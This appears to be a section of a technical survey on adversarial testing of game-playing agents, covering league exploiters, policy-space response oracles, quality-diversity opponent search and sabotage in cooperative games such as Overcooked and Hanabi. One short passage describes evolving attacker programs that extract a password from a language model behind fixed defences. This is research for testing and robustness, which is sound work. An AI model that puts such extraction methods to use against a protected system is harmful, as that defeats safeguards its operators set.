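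If each new policy responded only to the newest one, the sequence would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, and every policy in it would have an exploitability of 1. If each new policy instead responded to a uniform mixture over the population, the second round would add paper again, because paper averages 0.5 against half rock and half paper, while scissors averages 0. Scissors would enter one or two rounds later.

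A main exploiter in AlphaStar's league approximates a best response to the newest main agents, while a league exploiter approximates a best response to a weighted mixture of the whole league. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this connection to best responses and note that their league gives different agents different targets. AlphaStar's main agents also keep training throughout, unlike the policies that Lanctot and colleagues' method adds one by one.

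A policy joins the population because it does well against the mixture, whether or not it differs from the other policies. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that does well against the mixture also differs from the others, since there are only three moves. In a large game, the best response may be a small variation on an old strategy, as with the ring attacks in Go.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation the method needs, because each new policy must be trained separately and play many games to fill in the table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the game simulation, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the number of games needed for training. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read.

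### Making exploiters cheaper and better

Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar's league depended on its scale when they tried to reproduce it for Zerg with one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of its speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of unit.

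Han and colleagues blame the exploiters' resets for much of the trouble. AlphaStar's main exploiters reset to the imitation network about once a day and could become competitive with the main agent within that time. Han and colleagues would have needed more than ten days per reset to train for as many steps. Their exploiters trained for fewer steps and were too weak to challenge the main agent, which never reset, and the gap widened as training went on.

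Their solution was to give exploiters better and more varied starting points. They fine-tuned the imitation network on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from the resulting networks. Other exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. They also used hand-written rules to teach the main agent some basic unit counters. After 57 days on 144 GPUs, the final agents beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters, the highest rank, 7–0 and 4–1. These scores show that the agents were strong, but a few games against each person are weak evidence of how exploitable they were.

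Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, instead changed what the exploiter gets rewarded for. An ordinary exploiter gets a reward only when the game ends. Theirs also gets a signal after every move, taken from the target's own estimate of its prospects:

reward = R − α · γ · max_a Q(s′, a)

Here R is the normal game reward, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, a) is the target's estimate of its result if it plays a there. The constant α sets the strength of the signal, and the second term does not apply at the end of the game. The exploiter earns more for moves that lower the target's estimate. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the second term so that it is never positive, which stops the exploiter from collecting rewards by repeating a cycle of moves.

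The test used For Honor, a sword-fighting game made by Ubisoft, and a small league with one main agent and one main exploiter on two GPUs. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of duels against the frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the new method finished 11 exploiters with each of three random seeds. Two versions with hand-designed rewards, one for landing hits and one for avoiding them, finished 9 with their best seeds, and the ordinary exploiter method finished fewer. Over about 100 hours, the new method finished 16 exploiters and the ordinary method finished 13.

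The main agent from the new league won 80.26% of duels against the main agent from the ordinary league, and at least 66.25% against each of the other two. However, these agents came from the best seeds and played only each other. Bairamian and colleagues did not train a fresh adversary against each finished agent, so the result shows that the new league's agent is stronger but only suggests that it is more robust. The number of finished exploiters also does not show how many of them won in different ways.

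Using the target's estimate of its winning chances may steer the search away from the most interesting weaknesses. KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% until just before it loses a ring, so this reward would penalise an exploiter for reaching the positions that lead to the capture. The signal is most helpful when the target's estimate falls as its position worsens. Bairamian and colleagues kept α between 0.005 and 0.1 in their main tests, partly because they expected the estimate to be wrong. These small values should limit the problem but not remove it.

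Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters particular strategies to pursue. Their Protoss agent, ROA-Star, draws on 193 strategies from human games, each described by the order in which a player constructs buildings and units. When an exploiter resets, it usually gets one strategy and keeps it until the next reset. There are three types:

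- Half of the resets produce an exploiter that learns a strategy the main agent carries out badly. It starts from the imitation network and looks for overlooked plans.
- In 30% of resets, the exploiter starts from the latest main agent and refines one of the main agent's most successful strategies. It looks for weaknesses in the details of controlling units.
- The remaining 20% are ordinary exploiters without an assigned strategy.

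The agents in this league also learn to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and they get a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar's method with the same resources and compared the two leagues after ten days. They measured each main agent's lowest win rate against any player in either league.

| | Copy of AlphaStar's method | ROA-Star |
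|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Diversity score of the exploiters | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The diversity score compares the units and technologies that exploiters use against a common opponent. It is 0 if two exploiters are identical and approaches 1 when all are very different. It measures difference only after training, and no exploiter gets a reward for raising it. The exploiters differ because they are assigned different strategies, so a weakness that none of the 193 strategies leads to could go unnoticed.

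The exploiters account for only part of the improvement. After five days, the AlphaStar copy's lowest win rate against the other main agents in the comparison was 6%, or 12% when its exploiters followed randomly chosen strategies. The lowest win rate was about 20% with either the new exploiters or the opponent prediction alone, and 50% with both. The copy had far less compute than the original AlphaStar. Han and colleagues' experience suggests that the method does much worse with limited compute, so the 1% is not an estimate for the AlphaStar that played humans.

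### League-trained agents still lose

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their copy of AlphaStar and concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. Their results support this explanation, since the main agent in their own system, ROA-Star, was stronger than the copy's, but its exploiters kept finding ways to challenge it. Both effects may have contributed to the decline in the original AlphaStar.

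AlphaStar still had weaknesses in its online evaluation. Huang and colleagues point to recorded games in which Grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar seldom scouted effectively, so it reacted badly. Vinyals and colleagues included a cannon rush among the 17 human strategies they used for testing, and the main agents did better over time against the test agents that played these strategies. Doing well against programs that used a strategy evidently did not make AlphaStar safe against skilled people who used it.

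AlphaStar also played online under anonymous accounts, so its human opponents could not study it and then play it again. Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation does not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated games. Huang and colleagues tested repeated play with ROA-Star after it had trained for 50 days. Three professional Protoss players each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and could watch replays in between. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. It led all three at first, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it, but none found a strategy that kept winning.

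Some leagues have no learned exploiters. The racing agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) face earlier versions of themselves 75% of the time and one of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. The fixed policies add variety, but they do not adapt to weaknesses the learning agent develops.

Training against exploiters that learn can make agents much harder to exploit. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), several agents have to share a resource fairly, and a selfish agent may try to take more than its share. A best response trained to take as much as it could scored 6 against agents with no protection, between 1.90 and 2.24 against agents that had practised against one fixed selfish opponent, and between 1.20 and 1.51 against agents that had practised against a growing pool of learned exploiters.

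But a new adversary can win after league training ends. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze agents for a fighting game and trained an exploiter against each of them with proximal policy optimisation. League training and policy-space response oracles generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained by ordinary single-player learning, but each exploiter eventually won more than half its games, and the one facing the league-trained agent won about 94%. Human players also beat these agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks.

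## Quality-diversity search over opponent strategies

League exploiters get no reward for finding a new way to win. A quality-diversity search can directly favour new ways of winning if its archive stores opponents. MADRID's archive instead stores football positions, and its opponents come from a fixed list. Most searches that evolve opponents have used small games and evolved both sides together.

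### Score and descriptor both depend on the opponent

In MADRID, a level's descriptor is the ball's position, which is known before anyone plays the level, whereas a strategy has no descriptor until it plays against an opponent. Suppose a cat chases a mouse and the archive sorts cats by the shape of their path. A cat that always runs toward the mouse traces a straight line if the mouse flees in a straight line and a curve if the mouse circles, so the same cat belongs in different cells of the archive depending on the mouse.

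The score has the same problem. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* considers games in which the two sides' scores always add up to 1. A cat that scores 0.9 may be strong, or it may have faced a weak mouse. An archive that keeps the highest-scoring cat in each cell would fill up with cats that faced weak mice.

A tester with one fixed target avoids both problems. Every candidate plays the same opponent, so the scores are comparable, each descriptor records how a candidate plays against that target, and ordinary MAP-Elites is enough. The problems arise when a search uses several opponents or replaces them as it goes. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) deliberately do both in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, because they think fixing one side limits what a search can discover.

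Opponent strategies are hard to search even when the target is fixed. A strategy is a whole program or neural network, and most random ones play very badly, whereas almost any set of coordinates makes a playable MADRID level.

### One generation of GAME

Anne and colleagues first tested their method, Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME), on Parabellum, a simulated battle between a Red and a Blue army. Each army has 160 units, 32 each of spearmen, archers, cavalry, healers and grenadiers. All units in an army follow the same behaviour tree, a small program that checks conditions, such as whether an enemy archer is within reach, and then chooses an action. An army's score is the amount of health it takes from the other army.

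The search works as follows:

1. Generate 100 random Blue trees and freeze them as opponents.
2. Give each frozen opponent its own archive, with room for 25 Red trees.
3. Pick one of the 100 opponents at random. Make a new Red tree by altering a stored tree or combining two, which may come from any of the archives.
4. Play the new tree against the chosen opponent, and record its score and descriptor.
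5. Offer the new tree to that opponent's archive only.
6. After 100,000 battles, pool all the stored Red trees, sort them into 100 groups with similar descriptors, and keep the highest-scoring tree in each group.
7. Freeze these 100 Red trees as the new opponents and evolve Blue trees against them.

Anne and colleagues ran 20 such generations, switching sides each time. Every tree in an archive has met the same opponent, so comparisons within an archive are fair. Finding diverse strategies takes more battles this way, since each opponent's archive gets only about 1,000 battles per generation, or 40 per cell.

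The method also carries some trees over to the new archives. Before Blue evolves again, the 100 Blue trees that Red just trained against each play all 100 new Red opponents, and these 10,000 battles supply the archives' first entries.

CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with text, converts five video frames of each battle into a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. A grid is unusable at that size, because splitting each number into just two ranges would give 2²⁵⁶⁰ cells. GAME therefore uses cells that can move, each centred on the descriptor of one stored battle. If a new battle is farther from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it replaces one of those two. Otherwise, the new tree replaces the tree in the nearest cell if it scores higher.

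### What GAME found

Anne and colleagues compared the full method with six variations, running each three times. In a tournament between the best trees from every run, the full method was significantly stronger than all the variations except one, which stored a single tree per opponent instead of 25. That variation's results varied widely between runs, and by the last generations it produced almost no trees that posed a new challenge to the other side.

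Two other variations replaced the video descriptor, one with the units' positions and one with remaining health and battle length. Both covered less of the range of possible battles than the full method, but Anne and colleagues measured that range with the same video descriptor that the full method searches, which favors the full method. Both variations also lost in the tournament, which does not have this bias.

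In one run the two sides adapted to each other. The share of Red trees that attacked the weakest enemy archer rose from 0% to 40% over 16 generations, while the share of Blue trees that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs.

All the battles used the same random seed. When Anne and colleagues replayed one run's tournament with another seed, individual battle scores changed by 0.18 on average, a large amount if 1 means destroying the entire enemy army. The ranking of the trees barely changed (correlation 0.96). A single battle is therefore an unreliable way to compare two trees, but a tree's average over many opponents is reliable.

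Two further experiments compared GAME with searches against fixed opponents, which more closely resemble testing a pretrained agent. In the first, soft robots made of up to 25 blocks tried to push each other away from the centre of an arena. A one-sided search against random robots covered slightly more kinds of behaviour than GAME (42.5% against 38.8%), but its best robots were weaker. The score depends on being closer to the centre than the opponent, so a robot that already beats slow opponents gains nothing by getting faster.

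The other experiment evolved decks for the card game Hearthstone, with a simple rule-based program playing the cards. Ordinary MAP-Elites evolved decks against one fixed starter deck, while GAME evolved both players' decks, with the same number of evaluations per side. GAME's decks were significantly stronger in 7 of 10 comparisons, with no significant difference in the other three. But when Anne and colleagues tested both collections against the starter deck, the MAP-Elites decks covered 62% to 72% of the descriptor grid, while GAME's covered 27% to 38%. The best decks from the two methods scored within 1.5 life points of each other, out of 30.

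On this evidence, the one-sided search is the better choice for a tester with a fixed target. Its decks overfit to their opponent, which is a fault in general play but useful for attacking that opponent. GAME makes more sense when the target will change or when the tester wants opponents for training.

### Choosing opponents by tournament

To choose the next opponents (step 6), GAME groups strategies by descriptors recorded against different opponents and then compares their scores. This favours strategies that happened to face weak opponents, which is the problem that the separate archives solve.

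*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, by much the same team, replaces this rule. It uses 50 opponents with 20 cells each, so a generation ends with up to 1,000 stored strategies. Each strategy plays all 50 current opponents, for a total of up to 50,000 matches, and the results rank those opponents from easiest to hardest for that strategy. If one cat does better against mouse A than mouse B, and another cat does the reverse, they pose different challenges, regardless of how their paths look on video. The method sorts the strategies into 50 groups with similar rankings and keeps the one with the highest average score in each group.

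The paper also tests a rule based on the Pareto front, the strategies that no other strategy matches or beats against every opponent. This rule did about as well as the ranking rule on some measures and worse on others. The baseline chose the next opponents at random. All the versions got 1.5 million matches in total, which covered both the search and the tournaments.

### Two measures for a set of strategies

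A final tournament compared the sets that the different versions produced. Write f(s, o) for the score of strategy s against opponent o, S for the set under evaluation, and O for the pool of all opposing strategies, which here contains 4,000 from 80 runs. Expertise measures whether S contains a counter to every opponent:

Expertise(S) = min over o in O of [ max over s in S of f(s, o) ]

For each opponent, the formula takes the best score that any member of S achieves, and then it reports the lowest of these. The adversarial quality-diversity score measures how many opponents it takes to defeat the entire set:

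AQD(S) = the size of the smallest C ⊆ O such that every s in S has some o in C with f(s, o) < 0.5

In a rock-paper-scissors example, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the pool contains all three moves.

| Set S | Expertise | AQD score |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 3 |

When S contains all three moves, it has a winning reply to every move, and no two opponents can defeat all its members. Reversing the order of min and max gives a third measure, robustness, which is the highest worst-case score of any single member. Robustness is 0 for all three sets because every move loses to something. The order of min and max matters here, but it didn't matter in the formula for the value of a game because a player there could mix moves at random.

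Neither Expertise nor the AQD score counts the ways of beating one fixed target. If O contains only the target, Expertise is the best member's score, which a single adversary could match. The AQD score then has no value if any member avoids losing to the target. A tester still needs a descriptor and a check that the successful strategies differ.

### Pong, a cat and a mouse, and two pairs of runners

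The tests used three games: two-player Pong, a chase between a fast cat that turns slowly and a slower mouse that turns instantly, and a game in which two pursuers chase two evaders around an obstacle. The figures below are medians over 20 runs.

| Side | Expertise, ranking rule | Expertise, original rule | AQD score, ranking rule | AQD score, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
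| Pong, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| Cat | 0.81 | 0.47 | 2 | 1 |
| Mouse | 0.55 | 0.53 | 3 | 2 |
| Pursuers | 0.58 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Evaders | 0.76 | 0.56 | 3 | 3 |

The cat's result is the clearest. A cat that catches the mouse after t seconds, within the five-second limit, scores 1 − t/10. An Expertise of 0.81 therefore means that for every mouse in the pool, the set contains a cat that catches it in 1.9 seconds or less. With the original rule, at least one mouse escaped every cat. Even the best single cat won only 56.7% of its matches, so the set is far stronger than any one cat, provided someone knows which mouse is coming and can pick the right cat, as a tester with a frozen target can.

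Several measures did not improve. In Pong, Expertise stayed at 0.50 with every rule, because some opponents could always be held to a draw but never beaten, and robustness was always 0. Robustness barely changed for the mouse, the pursuers and the evaders. The AQD scores never got far above 3, so a handful of opponents could defeat any of the sets. The paper takes this as a sign that these games don't allow many different winning strategies.

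Coverage measures the diversity of a set of strategies as the share of 50 behavioral groups it reaches. In the game with pursuers and evaders, choosing opponents at random gave slightly higher coverage than the ranking rule (55% against 52% for the pursuers) but lower Expertise (0.49 against 0.58), so the more varied set was less useful. The original video-based rule did no better overall than random choice.

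All the strategies in these games are networks with fewer than 1,000 weights, evolved from scratch against one another. According to the paper, the networks' small size may be why so few winning strategies exist. The experiments don't include attacks on a strong, pretrained agent, so they show how to build a varied set of opponents but not whether those opponents would beat an agent like TiZero or KataGo.

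### Language models as authors of strategies

Random changes to a program usually break it. A language model can make larger changes that still work, and two projects use language models to write the strategies in a quality-diversity search.

The workshop paper *Quality-Diversity Self-Play* introduced the idea in 2024, and Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, developed it. Their main game, Car Tag, is the same chase as cat-and-mouse. The search keeps one archive of pursuers and one of evaders, each beginning with a single simple Python program written by a person. It repeats these steps, alternating between the sides:

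1. Show a language model (GPT-4o) a pursuer and an evader, the result of their matches, and some programs similar to the one it should improve on. Ask for a new kind of strategy.
2. Convert the new program's text into a list of 64 numbers and use them to find the most similar programs in the archive.
3. Ask the language model whether the new program is truly different from these. If it is, add it to the archive.
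4. If it isn't, compare its results with those of its nearest neighbour and keep the better of the two.

The tester does not need to choose descriptor axes, because the language model judges what counts as different. The search produced 250 policies per side. Some pursuers planned ahead with tree search or genetic algorithms, and others predicted the evader's path with statistical filters. The best evaders were simpler. They estimated the pursuer's direction from its recent movements and stepped out of the way. Some other evaders used imaginary points on the plane to hide beside or avoid.

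Dharna and colleagues compared this method with a version that only improved its strategies, one that only looked for new ones, and one that got no feedback from matches. The full version had the highest combined score for quality and diversity. The workshop abstract also reports that it found better policies than the others, but the evidence in the later paper is mixed. In that paper, the improvement-only version found the highest-rated evader, and the differences between the best policies were not statistically significant. Even the version without feedback wrote good pursuers, so Dharna and colleagues suspect that language models have already learned textbook methods for this kind of problem.

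*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which two or more short programs, called warriors, run in the same 8,000-cell memory and each tries to make the others crash. A warrior can scatter instructions that kill any program that runs them, copy itself to many places, or scan the memory for enemies to attack.

In each round, the method evolves a new warrior to beat all the previous rounds' winners together. It does this with MAP-Elites, using a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) to modify the warriors. The descriptor axes are the number of parallel threads a warrior starts and the amount of memory it uses. When Kumar and colleagues removed the diversity by putting every candidate in a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

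Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against 294 human-written warriors, with one 1,000-step search for each. Each search attacks a fixed target, though the target is a short program and not a trained agent.

| Warriors | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the language model without any search | 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight attempts | 22.1% together |
| Warriors evolved against each target | 89.1% together, 96.3% counting draws |
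| One evolved warrior on its own | 27.9% on average, counting draws |

The gap between the last two rows shows how specialised the evolved warriors are. Each does well against its own target but loses to most other opponents, much like the adversaries trained against KataGo. Kumar and colleagues report only the best warrior from each search, not how many different ways of beating the target each archive contained.

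Further rounds make the warriors more general. Kumar and colleagues started 96 longer runs from different human warriors and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human ones. Warriors from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of them, and one warrior beat about 80%. Training against all earlier winners, instead of only the latest, cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. The strongest warriors tended to start many threads and use little memory.

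Over the rounds, warriors from separate runs also became more similar in which opponents they beat, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend is weak and only visible when many runs are averaged. This is a potential problem for Dharna and colleagues' method, which judges novelty partly from the program's text, because two programs with very different code may win and lose against the same opponents. The convergence also means that adding more opponents to the training pool is a poor way to collect different exploits, since a warrior that has to beat them all loses its specialisation.

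### Searches against a fixed agent

Few studies have searched for varied opponents against a fixed agent. Dharna and colleagues evolved only the attackers in a game where the attacker tries to get a password from a language model protected by one of seven fixed defences of increasing strength. For each of the first six defences, the archive contained an attacker that beat it. None beat the seventh, which combines the protections of four earlier ones, and no single program combined the strategies that beat those four separately.

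*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a game agent. The researchers work at Electronic Arts, where people test the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26 for tricks that always score, and have to test it again after every change to the game. Their method trains a population of scoring agents using a form of reinforcement learning extended to keep the agents from all settling on one solution. In one experiment it found six scoring strategies, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

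That is good evidence that the method can recover known weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that the method finds weaknesses people miss, and a goalkeeper facing shots is a narrower target than a whole football team. Unlike MAP-Elites, the search uses reinforcement learning, which can train a capable attacker from experience where randomly mutating a network would be very slow.

Testers can also produce variety by adjusting the adversary's reward by hand. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) attacks trained controllers for four-legged robots by disturbing their commands and sensor readings. Each training run settled on one attack, as in Go, but three weightings of the reward terms each produced a different failure: the robot fell over, hit its own leg with its body, or pushed a knee motor past its limit. The reward weights serve as a descriptor here, but the tester has to know in advance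 which failures to target.

No published study appears to have run a quality-diversity search over opponent policies against a self-trained agent as strong as KataGo or TiZero. One obstacle is that an untrained player would lose every game to KataGo, and an archive of only losing players gives the search little to improve on. GAME did not have this problem because its first random networks played equally random opponents. Training against a sequence of older, weaker networks, as Wang and colleagues did, could help, but each cell might then need its own long training run.

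A language model could shorten the early part of the search, since Kumar and colleagues needed only 1,000 steps per target. People have learned the ring attack by studying a few games, so it can be described in words, and a language model might turn that description into a program. However, carrying out the attack against KataGo takes well over a hundred accurate moves, while Core War programs contain at most 100 instructions. TiZero would be an easier first target because its saved earlier versions could fill the first cells of an archive.

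## Adversaries in games that are partly cooperative

In most of the games covered so far, the adversary gained whatever the target lost. In the cooking game Overcooked, two chefs share a kitchen and a score. An agent for this game can still have weaknesses, such as a habit that a new partner doesn't share, but the tester has to search over partners instead of opponents. Rewarding a partner for making the target score badly doesn't work, because the partner can earn that reward by refusing to cook.

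### Sabotage

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, meaning that the adversary acts against its own interest in the underlying game. A game with the same structure as their first example shows the problem. Two agents meet in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. The adversary can also lie down across the corridor. Both agents get the same score:

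| | Adversary keeps left | Adversary keeps right | Adversary lies down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target keeps left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Target keeps right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the target's score always lies down. Every target then gets −1, so the test doesn't distinguish good targets from bad ones. The target would also learn nothing from training against this adversary, because it gets −1 whichever option it picks.

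In a zero-sum game, making the target lose is the same as winning, so this kind of sabotage can't arise.

### The best reply to some partner

Lauffer and colleagues add a condition to the adversary's objective. The adversary A should make the target T score as badly as possible, but A has to be a best response to at least one partner P:

minimise V(T, A) over all A, subject to A ∈ BR(P) for some P

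BR(P) is the set of best responses to P. Lying down is never a best response, so the condition rules it out. If the target always keeps left, the adversary can still keep right, because that is the best response to a partner who keeps right. The target then scores 0, and this failure is informative because the target could have avoided it. A target that chooses each side half the time averages 0.5 whether the adversary keeps left or right.

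In a two-player zero-sum game, the condition changes nothing. The adversary that hurts the target T most is a best response to T, so P can be T.

It is hard to check directly whether a neural network is a best response to some unknown partner. Rational Policy Gradient, the method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, gets round this by training a third agent, the manipulator, to play the part of P. The adversary trains to score as well as it can with the manipulator. The manipulator's goal is to be the kind of partner that teaches the adversary habits that don't suit the target. Each round works as follows:

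1. Copy the adversary. The copy plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a better joint score.
2. The updated copy plays with the target.
3. The method calculates how a small change to the manipulator would have changed what the copy learned, and therefore the target's score. It adjusts the manipulator so that this score falls.
4. The real adversary takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

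In the corridor, the manipulator would learn to keep right, because an adversary that adapts to the manipulator will then block a target that keeps left. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

The manipulator could cheat by training the adversary in situations so unusual that it plays badly with everyone else. To prevent this, the adversary also spends a small part of its training cooperating with the target, with a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

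Lauffer and colleagues do not prove that the resulting adversary is a true best response to any policy. The calculation in step 3 is noisy, so the method needs large batches of games, but their runs took at most 24 hours on one GPU.

The same change applies to several existing attacks. Lauffer and colleagues adapted the method Gleave and colleagues used on simulated robots, and a version of it in which the target keeps learning. They also adapted an attack based on regret, in which a second agent learns to cooperate with the adversary, and the adversary is rewarded for how much more that agent scores than the target. The second agent has the same role as the saved versions of TiZero in MADRID, but the method trains it instead of taking it from a list.

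### Coins that match

Lauffer and colleagues tested these attacks in STORM, a game in which two agents walk around a grid and collect green and red coins. When the agents interact, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both score 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. In this experiment, neither agent could see where the other was.

The table shows the average scores of five targets, each trained in a different way and then frozen.

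| How the target trained | Score at end of training | Plain adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary using regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| As one of a diverse set, with the new method | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Regret training, without the new method | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret training, with the new method | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training, with the new method | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

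The plain adversary collected no coins, so every target scored 0 with it. Two other targets, which had trained with partners that sabotaged them, scored 0 in every test and had apparently learned nothing.

The rational adversary lowered the self-play target's score only from 0.98 to 0.96. The regret version lowered it to 0.16, so the rational adversary had missed an existing weakness. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that both attacks find weaknesses, but they also describe the rational adversary as inconsistent, which fits these figures better. A rational adversary that fails to hurt its target is therefore weak evidence of robustness, as with failed searches in zero-sum games.

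### A partner that goes the other way round

In Overcooked, the chefs cook onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. Lauffer and colleagues attacked a self-play agent in a small kitchen called the cramped room. The agent scores 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 with their rational adversary.

The target expects the two chefs to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moves counterclockwise. They meet, each waits for the other to get out of the way, and hardly any soup gets delivered. Neither direction is better, and a human partner could easily prefer counterclockwise, so this failure could occur without malice. Lauffer and colleagues don't report how well the adversary scores with a partner that also goes counterclockwise, which would show how competent the adversary is.

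### Sets of partners that don't fit together

Other researchers had already encountered sabotage while trying to generate varied partners for training and testing. In adversarial diversity, each policy in a set is rewarded for scoring well with a copy of itself and penalised for scoring well with the others. Low scores between different policies (cross-play) should mean they have learned different conventions, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise. But a policy can also score low with the others by recognising an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game.

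Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured how often adversarially trained agents sabotage the game. Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints so that they can play the cards in the right order. A perfect game scores 25, and three wrong cards end the game with a score of 0. Cui and colleagues trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four existing agents. Their baseline method rewarded a new agent normally when it played with itself and reversed the reward when it played with the existing agent. The resulting agents scored about 24 with themselves, but with the existing agents they knowingly played between 1.1 and 2.4 unplayable cards per game.

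Their own method prevents the new agent from working out who its partner is. At every move, it picks at random whether the partner is the existing agent or the new agent itself. It then redraws the hidden cards to fit what the new agent has seen, as if the chosen partner had made all the earlier moves. Deliberately bad play would therefore often hurt the new agent's own score. Knowingly bad plays fell to at most 0.1 per game, close to the normal rate of mistakes, and the new agents still scored about 24 when paired with themselves.

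The scores with other partners show that these agents had learned real conventions. One agent, trained to be incompatible with a bot that prefers hints about card numbers, scored about 2 with that bot but about 20 with a bot that prefers hints about colours. The baseline agent trained for the same purpose scored about 1 with the colour bot, because it sabotaged any partner that wasn't a copy of itself.

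Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, had already used MAP-Elites to generate varied Hanabi partners. MAP-Elites gets its variety from the descriptor, so it doesn't need to reward agents for scoring low with other agents, a reward that leads to sabotage. The drawback is weak play. Cui and colleagues note that an earlier version of that work relied on simple rule-based agents and produced none that scored above 19.

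### Handshakes

Redrawing hidden cards works only in games with hidden information, and in Overcooked both chefs see the whole kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents in that game develop "handshakes". For example, a chef puts a plate in an odd place, where a copy of itself would pick it up. If its partner doesn't pick it up, the chef treats the partner as unfamiliar and sabotages the game.

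The CoMeDi method adds games that begin with a random mixture of moves from the agent's own partner and an unfamiliar one. At a random moment, without notice, the game switches to normal cooperation, and the agent gets the ordinary reward from then on. The agent can therefore no longer infer from a missed handshake that sabotage will be rewarded.

Sarkar and colleagues used Balance Beam to test how much weight to give these games. In Balance Beam, two players on a line of five spots score by landing on the same spot, and a player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers trained a second policy to differ from an existing one.

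| Weight of the mixed games | Score with a copy of itself (best is 2) | Games with the first policy in which a player steps off | Games with the first policy that get a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

Too little weight fails to remove sabotage or other poor moves, and too much makes the second policy resemble the first. The best weight presumably varies by game.

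In a kitchen where the chefs easily get in each other's way, 25 people played with an agent trained on a set of CoMeDi partners. They averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 with an agent trained on partners generated without the mixed games, 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner. The CoMeDi partners were therefore useful for training, even if the mixed games had not removed all the sabotage.

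### Sabotage that survives the remedies

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the whole problem, and they give a game with a single move to show why. Player X chooses A or B, and player Y chooses C, D or E:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A with C and B with E are two good, different pairs of policies. If the first pair switches from C to D, it loses only 0.1 in its own games, but the score of B with the first pair's player Y falls from 0 to −1. Rewarding low cross-play scores therefore favours D. The players make only one move and see nothing beforehand, so they cannot recognise their partners, and confusing them about who their partner is changes nothing. Lauffer and colleagues' condition excludes D because C scores higher whatever player X does.

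The same difference appeared in larger games. In the cramped room, policies trained with CoMeDi scored 220 with themselves but only 2 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser. Policies trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both cases. In STORM, the Rational Policy Gradient policies preferred different colours, but adapted to partners with the other preference and collected a matching coin. In a version of STORM with a square that takes points from both players, CoMeDi's policies learned to use the square against unfamiliar partners, while the Rational Policy Gradient policies avoided it.

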